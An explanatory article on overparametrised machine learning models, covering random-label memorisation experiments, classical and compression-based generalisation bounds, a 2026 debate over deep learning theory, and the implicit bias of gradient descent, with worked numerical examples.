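# Overparametrisation in machine learning: how large models generalise and why their reliability is hard to guarantee

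## What overparametrisation means and why many models fit the same data

A machine learning model is overparametrised when it has enough adjustable numbers to fit its training data in many different ways. Many neural networks are overparametrised. Large networks often do well on new data, although statisticians considered overparametrisation a mistake for most of their field's history. They expected a model that could match even the errors in its training data to do badly on anything new. The same data and training procedure could still have produced another model with an equally good test score, and the two might give different answers on cases outside the test.

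Here, a model is a formula that turns an input (an image, a patient's record, a stretch of text) into an output such as a label or a number. Training adjusts numbers in the formula, called parameters, using examples with known answers. The loss measures how wrong the model is on each example. For numerical answers, it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. The training error is the average loss over these examples. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, contrast it with the risk, the average loss over everything the source of the data might produce. The risk is what a user cares about, but nobody can compute it because nobody has all the data.

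Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce training error. A model with one parameter, w, might predict w·x and be trained on one example with input 2 and answer 6. At w = 1 the prediction is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves w in the direction opposite to the slope, by the slope's size times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.64. The next step moves w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a neural network applies the same procedure to millions or billions of parameters at once. In practice, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), each step uses only a small batch of the examples, and one pass through all of them is called an epoch.

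To estimate the risk, developers hold back a random share of the examples before training and measure the model's error on them. This is called the in-distribution test, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data and were collected in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good result as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from that source. The contract doesn't cover individual cases or data from elsewhere. If a clinic buys a different camera or takes in patients from another region, the data the model is used on will differ from its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it means the old score no longer guarantees the model's average performance.

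### Why too many parameters looked like a mistake

Suppose someone has twenty noisy measurements of a smooth curve and wants to recover the curve with a polynomial. A straight line has two parameters and cannot bend, so it will miss the shape whichever twenty measurements it gets. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. A polynomial with twenty coefficients can pass through every point exactly, noise and all, and a fresh set of twenty measurements would send it somewhere quite different between the points. That sensitivity is variance. For squared loss, the expected error on new data splits exactly into three parts:

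expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The noise term is the part of the answers that no model could predict. Adding parameters lowers the bias and raises the variance, so on the classical account the test error follows a U-shaped curve. The error falls while the model is too rigid, reaches a minimum at the "sweet spot", then rises as the model begins to fit accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting. The balance between bias and variance is called the bias-variance trade-off. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Physicists gave a similar warning. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (Jin and Yuan, 2024) recalls that Enrico Fermi quoted John von Neumann's remark, "With four parameters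 I can fit an elephant", when criticising a model of Freeman Dyson's in 1953.

Theory as well as experience supported the warning. If the set of functions that a model can express is small enough, the training error is close to the risk for all of them at once, so the function that fits the sample best will also do nearly as well as any of them on new data. This guarantee doesn't apply to a model that can fit anything, because its training error would be low whatever the answers were. Classical theory, as Bartlett and colleagues review it, therefore gave no reason to expect an overparametrised model to predict well.

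That was the mainstream view, but not everyone held it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that by the mid-1990s Bayesian statisticians were routinely fitting models with more parameters than data points. The classical argument doesn't rule out such models generalising well, because it concerns every function a model could express. Training returns only one of those functions, and how well the model generalises depends heavily on which one.

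### One example, two parameters

The problem already appears in full in a model that fits on one line. Let the model be w1·x1 + w2·x2, and let the training data consist of a single example with input (1, 2) and answer 5. An exact fit requires

w1 + 2·w2 = 5

which is one equation in two unknowns. The setting (1, 2) satisfies it, since 1 + 4 = 5. So does (3, 1), since 3 + 2 = 5, and so does every other point on the line through those two, (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for any number t. The loss is zero all along this line. Its slope is zero there too, so gradient descent comes to rest at whichever point of the line it reaches.

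On a new input (x1, x2), the model with parameters (1, 2) predicts x1 + 2·x2, and the model with parameters (3, 1) predicts 3·x1 + x2. These predictions differ by 2·x1 − x2, so they agree exactly when x2 is twice x1, meaning the new input is a multiple of the training input.

| Input | Prediction with parameters (1, 2) | Prediction with parameters (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the training input | 5 | 5 |
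| (2, 4) | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 20) | 50 | 50 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

If the data source only produces inputs whose second number is twice the first, both models will get the same score on an in-distribution test, however many cases it contains. More training data of the same kind would not help either, because the input (2, 4) with answer 10 yields the old equation multiplied by two. A single example whose second number is not twice the first would determine both weights. If the input (1, 0) has the answer 3, for instance, then w1 must be 3 and w2 must be 1.

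Fitting n examples exactly with a linear model that has p parameters imposes at most n independent equations on those parameters. If an exact fit exists, the parameters can move in at least p − n independent directions without changing any prediction on the training data. With 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, there are at least 9,000 such directions. The idea also applies to neural networks, although they are not linear and their geometry is more complicated. Bartlett and colleagues treat "under-constrained" and "overparametrized" as equivalent.

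A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. In the example, a method biased towards using as few inputs as possible would arrive at the point (5, 0) or (0, 2.5) on the line, and a method biased towards equal weights would give both parameters the value 5/3. All three solutions fit the training data equally well, but on the input (1, 0) they predict 5, 0 and about 1.67 respectively.

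Wilson argues that a soft preference of this kind works better than a hard limit on the number of parameters. He tests this on three curve-fitting problems, using a second-degree polynomial, a fifteenth-degree polynomial, and a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. The penalised model did as well as or better than the other two at every sample size, because it used the high powers only where it needed them to fit the data. These are one-dimensional toy problems, but they show that a large parameter count need not do harm.

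It is hard to say which preference is right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that even "choose the simplest fit" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to write the model down. The two-parameter model illustrates this. Measuring the second input in units twice as large changes the training input to (1, 1), so the equal-weights rule now yields (2.5, 2.5). Its prediction on the input (1, 0) rises from 1.67 to 2.5, although only the units have changed. A preference for simple solutions can therefore lead to good predictions only if the chosen notion of simplicity happens to suit the problem.

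### Different parameters, same function

Infinitely many exact fits need not mean infinitely many behaviours. A hidden unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function σ to it, and passes the result on with an outgoing weight. With two hidden units and one input, the network's output is

a1·σ(w1·x) + a2·σ(w2·x)

Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the list of parameters but not the sum. A layer of ten hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 such orderings, all of which compute the same function. Often the parameters can also be varied continuously without changing the function. For example, if σ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, as is common, then doubling w1 and halving a1 leaves the sum the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many such transformations, including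 some in the attention layers of language models.

Parameter multiplicity means that different parameter settings produce the same function. It matters to people who study how training moves through the space of parameters, or who want to average two networks. A user cannot notice it, because the outputs are the same for every possible input.

The models (1, 2) and (3, 1) are an example of function multiplicity because they are different functions that agree on the data. Zhao and colleagues define such cases separately. Some parameter changes preserve the outputs only on a given batch of data, and others preserve only the average loss over one distribution. Networks related in these weaker ways are not guaranteed to behave similarly on other data.

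Only function multiplicity, where models that fit the same data compute different functions, affects reliability. A large distance between the parameters of two trained networks is therefore not in itself a reason to worry, and neither is the existence of infinitely many solutions to the training problem. Checking whether two networks compute different functions requires running both on the same inputs, including some unlike the training data.

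### Why counting parameters is a rough measure

Defining an overparametrised model as one with more parameters than training examples works well enough for a linear model with a single output. For other models, the definition has to be used more carefully. Wilson calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity" and notes that many language models are not overparametrised.

The number of parameters needed for an exact fit can depend on the number of outputs as well as the number of examples. A model that sorts images into classes has one output per class to get right for each image, so Belkin and colleagues multiply the number of examples by the number of classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has roughly a million examples in a thousand classes. By this count, an exact fit might take about a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on ImageNet at the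 time had.

A model with only one parameter can also be very flexible. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α. Yet there are sets of points, of any size, for which we can match every possible pattern of plus and minus signs by choosing a suitable α for each pattern. In learning theory, this means the family has infinite VC dimension. Jin and Yuan mention a construction in which one parameter is enough to draw any shape.

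In other models most of the parameters do very little. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, studied linear regression with more parameters than examples and found that n examples determine only n dimensions of the solution, however many parameters the model has. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, propose counting the directions that the data determine, which they call effective dimensionality. Each direction contributes λ/(λ + α), where λ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction and α is a small constant (unrelated to the α of the sine curves). For the two-parameter example, λ is 10 along the direction (1, 2) and 0 along the line of exact fits. With α = 0.1, the effective dimensionality is 10/10.1, or 0.99, so the data determine about one of the two directions.

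A low parameter count can also give false reassurance, because even plenty of data may not determine the parameters of a small model. D'Amour and colleagues show this with the textbook model of an epidemic, whose two parameters are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. In the early weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case numbers can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak of the ten-day disease, and about 1.5% at the peak of the one-day disease.

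D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so they knew the model was correct. Even so, fits that matched the early data equally well forecast peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the value of D where gradient descent happened to start. Epidemiologists address this by using other information, such as clinical data on how long patients carry the virus.

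D'Amour and colleagues also found a case in real data, in polygenic risk scores, which are linear models that predict a trait by adding up the contributions of many genetic variants. Many variants are nearly collinear, meaning that they vary together, much as x2 always doubled x1 above. Practitioners therefore group them into clusters and keep one variant from each, and which one they keep hardly affects test performance. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants. Their performance varied far more on "non-British" participants, and a score's rank in one test was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135). The standard rule for choosing variants performed slightly better than the rest on the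 British data but no better on the other group.

Training a model with this kind of freedom returns one solution out of many. In large networks, that solution usually predicts well on new data of the same kind, and the first question is why. The second is how much of the model's behaviour, when it does predict well, depends on the data and how much depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the starting value of D.

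## Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether large networks are less flexible than their parameter counts suggest. If training could only reach well-behaved functions, a low training error would be evidence that a network will do well on new data, and the classical guarantee would apply. They replaced the labels in standard image training sets with random ones and trained the same networks again. One picture of a dog might now be labelled "aeroplane" and the next "frog". No rule connects these labels to the pictures, so a network can only get them right by memorising each picture's label.

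### What the networks could fit

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained reduced versions of two well-known convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They also trained two plain networks, with one and three hidden layers of 512 units, that don't have this assumption about images built in. The four networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters each, or 24 to 35 per training image.

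All four fitted the random labels almost perfectly, with training accuracies between 99.3% and 100%. On the test images they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes. The learning rate schedule needed no adjustment. Training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. When a reader there asked what the experiment would have looked like if the classical theory had been right, the essayist replied that random labels might have needed a hundred times more steps, or that the networks might have failed to fit them at all.

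Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting the images rather than the labels. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted the training data in every case. They started fitting the noise sooner than real photographs with random labels, possibly because two noise images differ more from each other than two photographs of dogs do.

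The researchers also tested cases between true and fully random labels by replacing each label with a random class with probability p. At p = 0.5, about 55% of the labels are still right, because one random replacement in ten is correct. The networks again fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with p to 90%. A single training run could therefore capture the remaining regularities and also memorise the exceptions.

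A full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels assigned to ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among the thousand classes.

A theorem in the same paper shows that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorise any list of target values for n examples with d input numbers each. The construction multiplies each input by a fixed vector of d weights, so that every example becomes a different number, and sorts the examples by that number. It then uses n hidden units, each with a threshold just below one of the examples. Each unit outputs zero if the number is below its threshold, and otherwise outputs how far the number is above it. The lowest example therefore activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so we can choose the n outgoing weights one at a time.

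Suppose three examples are mapped to 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and target values 1, 0 and 1. The first example requires 0.5·w1 = 1, so w1 = 2. The second requires 1.5·2 + 0.5·w2 = 0, so w2 = −6. The third requires 2.5·2 + 1.5·(−6) + 0.5·w3 = 1, so w3 = 10. Any other targets would have worked too. For the CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 2n + d comes to 102,352 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in their networks. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training finds such weights in networks nobody designed for the purpose.

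### Turning the regularisers off

The usual defence against overfitting is regularisation, a deliberate pressure towards simpler solutions. Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step, and dropout switches off random units during training. People usually count data augmentation as regularisation too. It trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as random crops, on the assumption that a cropped photo of a dog should keep the label "dog". If large networks generalised only because of these techniques, switching them off should ruin test accuracy.

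| Network (CIFAR-10) | Test accuracy, regularisers on | Test accuracy, regularisers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

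With regularisers "on", the convolutional networks used random cropping and weight decay, and the plain networks used only weight decay. The random-label runs used neither. Turning all the regularisers off lowered accuracy by about five percentage points at most. Architecture mattered far more, since the small Inception beat the plain networks by over 30 points with or without regularisers.

The ImageNet results are less clear-cut. Test accuracy was 77.84% with all regularisers, 72.95% with data augmentation alone and 59.80% with none. Zhang and colleagues stress that 59.80% is still hundreds of times better than chance, and conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the error on new data. That seems right about what makes generalisation possible at all. But a drop of 18 percentage points is large in practice, and *The paper that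 killed deep learning theory* understates it by claiming that regularisers barely affect test accuracy.

The claim that regularisation is "not sufficient" rests on runs in which regularisers failed to prevent memorisation. With both dropout and weight decay on, the large Inception still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was the small AlexNet, which didn't converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when weight decay was on, so a regulariser can sometimes block memorisation.

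### Why the classical bounds become empty

Classical theory measures the flexibility of the whole class of functions that a model can express. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is more or less the random-label experiment written as a formula. For inputs x1 to xn and a class H of functions that answer +1 or −1, it is

average over random signs σ of: the largest value, among all h in H, of (1/n)·(σ1·h(x1) + … + σn·h(xn))

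Each σi is +1 or −1 with equal chance and serves as a random label. The product σi·h(xi) is +1 where h matches the label and −1 where it doesn't. Suppose there are two inputs and the class has only two functions, "always +1" and "always −1". If the two signs agree, one of the functions matches both and the score is 1. If they differ, each function matches only one and the score is 0. The average score is therefore 1/2, and with 50,000 inputs the same class would average below 0.004. A class that can fit every pattern of signs scores 1 for any number of inputs.

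The textbook bound for two-class problems holds, with high probability, for all functions in the class at once:

risk ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + a small term that shrinks as n grows

If a network can fit random labels, its function class contains a match for nearly every draw of the signs, so the complexity is close to 1. Even with a training error of zero, the bound guarantees only that the risk is at most about 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of two, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same findings hold for related two-class problems.

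The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3, because a line can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen. The corresponding bound on the gap between training error and risk grows roughly as √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples, so it is small only when n is much larger than v. A network that can produce every labelling of its 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so √(v/n) is at least 1.

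Some theorists had looked at the training algorithm instead of the class. Uniform stability measures the most that replacing a single example can change the result of training. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it has the same value whether they are true or random. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turned this into a test for any proposed explanation. A measure that has the same value on natural and randomised data cannot explain why one network generalises and another doesn't.

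### Charging only for the function that training returns

Wilson accepts this verdict on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity but disagrees that theory had nothing else to offer. Those two measures penalise a model for every function it could express, while older results penalise it only for the function that training returned. The size of the penalty depends on a preference among functions, chosen before seeing the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, and the penalised polynomial in his curve-fitting test had one.

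The simplest result of this kind is the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function h under consideration satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

R(h) is the risk of h and R̂(h) is its training error. Δ is the range of the loss on a single example, which is 1 for an error rate, and n is the number of independent training examples. δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound false, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. P(h) is the prior, the weight given to h in advance, and all the weights add up to at most 1. "Countable" means that the functions can be listed, which is true of any functions a computer can store in a file.

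The proof divides a total failure probability δ among the functions, giving each function h a share P(h)·δ. For one function chosen in advance, the probability that its training error understates its risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). Setting this bound equal to P(h)·δ and solving for ε gives the square-root term. The shares add up to at most δ however many functions there are, so a large class does not by itself loosen the bound, but a function with a small weight P(h) needs a large ε.

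A convenient prior P halves the weight of a function h for every extra bit needed to describe it. Ideally, the description length is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces h. Nobody can compute this in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound. If the file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C·ln 2, plus a correction of 2·ln C, which is negligible here.

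The following figures are illustrative and don't come from the papers. Take n = 50,000, an error between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence. For a network that compresses to 5,000 bits, 5,000·ln 2 ≈ 3,466, and ln(1/0.05) adds about 3. Dividing the sum by 2n = 100,000 and taking the square root gives a gap of at most about 0.19. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes 50,000·log₂10, or about 166,000 bits. The same calculation then gives a bound of 1.07, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The small Inception takes up 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits per parameter, so it would have to be compressed about ten-thousandfold to bring the bound down to 0.19.

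So this bound passes the randomisation test: it can be informative for a network trained on true labels and must be empty for one that has memorised random labels. Wilson cites Dziugaite and Roy, who found this pattern in 2017 on images of handwritten digits. They used a related bound, called a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a spread Q of acceptable solutions. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior, which measures how far Q departs from the prior. If many neighbouring parameter settings work equally well, no bits are needed to single one out. Wilson also repeated the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that isn't a neural network. It also fitted every label, and its test accuracy fell gradually as more labels were wrong.

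The best of these bounds are fairly tight. For one CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters, Wilson reports a guaranteed error of at most 16.6% at 95% confidence. For comparison, the small Inception in the 2016 experiments got 11% to 14% of test images wrong. Developers don't need such a bound to find out how good a network is, because they can test it on held-out images. With 10,000 of these, the same formula without the prior term puts the true error at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. The compression bound is interesting because it uses only the training data, and so offers a reason for the good test result.

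The theory behind this reason was available in 2016. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* points out that a standard 2014 textbook already covered PAC-Bayes and bounds that treat functions unequally. But the informative numerical bounds for deep networks that Wilson cites came in 2017 and later. His claim that deep learning "never did" require rethinking generalisation is fair as a description of the theorems, but less fair to people in 2016 who wanted a useful bound for their network.

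### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Guessing at random gives a loss of log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits per token and is wrong 99.998% of the time. Theorists call a bound non-vacuous if it is better than random guessing, which is a low standard with this many tokens.

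The bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) meet it for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Compressing the network after ordinary training wasn't enough, even when the researchers stored each parameter with fewer bits (quantisation) and used an efficient code. They had to restrict training itself to a small set of directions in parameter space, using a method called SubLoRA, and this badly damaged the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) prints a sample from the version with the best of those bounds, which is mostly stray "the"s and "and"s with punctuation between them.

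That later work counts each token as a data point, whereas the earlier bounds counted whole documents. This makes n much larger, so a model can keep more bits for the same gap. The simple theorem above assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another, so token-level bounds need a version that allows for dependence. With this change, a quantised GPT-2 had a better bound and produced visibly more coherent, grammatical text.

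Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used bounds of this family to investigate why larger language models generalise better. They studied models that grow in proportion to their training data, which is the best use of a fixed amount of computing according to the Chinchilla scaling laws. Their bound on the generalisation gap depends on the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss, and the accuracy lost through quantisation at a fixed number of bits. As the models grow, the parameters per token stay constant while the variance and the quantisation loss fall, so the bound shrinks. These models have fewer parameters than training tokens, so the result is evidence about scale more than about overparametrisation.

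### What a bound computed after training leaves open

Researchers compute all these bounds after training. The bounds show that a network will do well on new data of the same kind if it fits its training data and compresses well. A network that fits random labels can't compress well, because random labels have no short description. With true labels, a network large enough to memorise 50,000 random ones could also fit the data while storing wrong answers for many other images. A bound can show afterwards that training found a better solution, but it doesn't explain why.

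Wilson concedes much of this. He cites evidence that larger networks favour compressible solutions more strongly, and calls the reason a "fascinating open question". He tentatively suggests that simple solutions take up far more of the parameter space, so training is more likely to find them. Others propose the implicit bias of the training algorithm as the explanation. The same gap came up in a discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong essayist. A defender of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, granted that showing generalisation to be possible doesn't explain why it happens.

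The bounds are also of little help in judging how reliable a network will be in use. Two networks with the same training error and the same compressed size get the same bound, even if they disagree about thousands of images. Like an in-distribution test, the bound applies only to data from the same distribution as the training data.

### The 2026 dispute over what theory should aim for

Many theorists no longer treat guarantees as the main goal. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that predicts what typically happens in training. They model it on physics, where one can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They cite simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, limits in which a network becomes infinitely wide, and laws that relate error to model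 size and amount of data. They are optimistic because anyone training a network can record every parameter at every step, which in their view leaves complexity as the obstacle.

The LessWrong essayist reviewed their paper in *Quick Paper Review* and thought the aim too modest. In a comment on the earlier essay, the essayist wrote that the approach had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". The essayist accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Learning mechanics has had one clear practical success so far, a set of rules known as μP for carrying over settings such as the learning rate from small networks to large ones, and the essayist notes that a simple toy model leads to much the same rules. Learning mechanics also offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone of auditing it.

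Within days the critic partly retracted this. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits the work on infinitely wide networks that produced μP with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. The critic still thinks that nobody has explained why overparametrised networks generalise, and that the 2016 result is "genuinely damning" for older approaches, including PAC-Bayes. The random-label experiment alone doesn't support so broad a claim, because it rules out only measures that give true and random labels the same value, and PAC-Bayes bounds give them different values.

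Simon and colleagues deliberately chose the modest aim, writing that their theory "should not aim to describe everything". That seems sensible for explaining why large networks usually do well on new data, since that question is about averages. It is less helpful for someone who has to rely on one trained network, because they cannot use a law relating error to size to find out whether their classifier recognises dogs by their shape or by the grass behind them. Simon and colleagues do hope to provide foundations for AI safety work, and the critic's complaint about auditing is stronger on that point.

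The two sides are closer on what remains to be explained. In the discussion under *Quick Paper Review*, the critic argued that random labels had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalisation must account for the particular function a network learns, if not the data itself. *thoughts on learning mechanics* lists as an open problem whether deep learning implicitly minimises some notion of functional complexity. A proof that it does would establish a step for which Wilson's argument currently relies on measurements of trained networks.

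## How training picks one solution among many

In linear regression, we can prove in a few lines which of the exact fits gradient descent will reach. This is the simplest case of implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions over others that comes from the training algorithm, without an added penalty. For deep networks, researchers have only partial results, and some doubt that the algorithm matters much.

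### The part of the starting point that never changes

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of each input number times its parameter. For a training example with input xi and answer yi, the squared loss is (w·xi − yi)², and its slope with respect to w is

2·(w·xi − yi)·xi

This is a number times the training input. Each step of gradient descent adds up such terms over several examples, so it changes w by some combination of the training inputs. The starting parameters are the sum of a combination of the training inputs and a remainder at right angles to all of them. Training can change only the combination, so the remainder stays the same however long training lasts and whatever batches it uses.

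If training starts from zero, the remainder is zero, so the exact fit w that gradient descent reaches is itself a combination of the training inputs. Let v be any other exact fit. Both give the same predictions on the training inputs, so v − w is at right angles to every one of them, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras,

|v|² = |w|² + |v − w|²

so v is further from zero than w. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit closest to zero. The same argument for another starting point shows that gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to that point.

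In the two-parameter example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the error at every step. A run starting at (0, 0) moves through (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 1.5) and approaches (1, 2). A run starting at (2, −1), which is at right angles to the training input, moves through (2.5, 0) and (2.75, 0.5) and approaches (3, 1). Both runs make the same prediction on the training input at every step, so a developer watching the training error could not tell them apart.

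Weight decay would remove most of the difference, because it also shrinks the remainder, and fitting the data does not increase it again. Both runs would then end near (1, 2).

### Other optimisers, other solutions

The proof depends on the exact form of the update. Developers train most language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent slopes. In the example, the slope for w2 is always twice the slope for w1. Adam's division cancels that factor of two, so both parameters move at the same rate and training that starts from zero ends at (5/3, 5/3).

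Writing the same model differently also changes which solution training picks. Suppose we replace w1 and w2 with the squares u1² and u2², and train u1 and u2 by ordinary gradient descent with small steps. The slope for each u then contains u as a factor, so each parameter grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Because the second input number is twice the first, u2 grows twice as fast as u1 relative to its size and soon becomes much larger.

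| Training procedure | Final weights (w1, w2) | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Squared parameters, both starting at 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |
| Squared parameters, both starting at 1 | (1.35, 1.82) | 1.35 |

All five fit the training example. With squared parameters and initial values near zero, gradient descent comes close to the solution that uses only one input, even though the training loss doesn't reward sparsity. Networks with several layers also multiply parameters together, so there is no reason to expect their implicit bias to favour the solution with the smallest parameter norm.

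### Classification and the largest margin

A classifier is correct when its output has the right sign. Training data are called separable if some linear model classifies all of them correctly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Daniel Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on separable data converges to the maximum-margin solution. Of the linear models that classify all the training data correctly, this is the one whose decision boundary is farthest from the nearest training example.

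A two-point example shows why. The input (1, 0) has the label +1, the input (−2, −1) has the label −1, and the model is w1·x1 + w2·x2. Each point's score is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the model is right. The scores are w1 for the first point and 2·w1 + w2 for the second. The loss for each point is e^(−score), which behaves almost the same as the logistic loss developers usually use once the scores are large.

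The parameters (1, 0) classify both points correctly, and (10, 0) give every possible input the same label as (1, 0) but have a much lower loss. Scaling up the parameters always lowers the loss but never brings it to zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing them without limit.

Each point pulls on the parameters in proportion to its remaining loss. The second point has the higher score, so its pull fades much sooner. No other point pulls on w2, so w2 levels off at about 0.46 when training starts from zero. But w1 keeps growing like ln t, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, so the direction of the parameters approaches (1, 0). The boundary for this direction is the line x1 = 0. It is at distance 1 from the nearest point, and no other line through the origin is further from its nearest point. With more data, the examples nearest the boundary still end up determining its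 direction, because those further away have almost no loss left.

Convergence is very slow. At t = 1,000 the direction is still 3.8 degrees away from (1, 0), and at t = 1,000,000 it is 1.9 degrees away, so halving the angle requires squaring the training time. In general, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout, because both points are on the right side of the boundary from the first step.

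The starting point also matters less here than in regression, where the remainder permanently affects the solution. In separable classification, the growing parameters eventually make its effect negligible, but only at the same logarithmic pace, so the model's boundary may still depend partly on the starting point when training stops after a realistic time.

### Very wide networks behave like linear models

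The regression proof carries over to neural networks if they are wide enough. Consider a layer of m hidden units whose outputs are added up and divided by √m, a common scaling. To change the network's output by a fixed amount, each parameter needs to move only by an amount of order 1/√m, because all m units contribute. With a million units, each parameter moves by about a thousandth of its usual size. Over such short distances the network's output is almost a straight-line function of its parameters:

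f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + g(x)·(w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the starting point and g(x) is the list of slopes of the output at w₀, one for each parameter. This is a linear model with g(x) in place of the input. For squared loss, gradient descent therefore reaches the exact fit closest to w₀.

The product g(x)·g(x′) measures how much a training step on x′ moves the prediction on x. Arthur Jacot and colleagues named it the neural tangent kernel in 2018. In the two-parameter model, g(x) is x, so the kernel between (1, 2) and (2, −1) is 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0. Training on (1, 2) therefore doesn't change the prediction on (2, −1), which stays at 0 in the run from (0, 0) and at 5 in the run from (2, −1).

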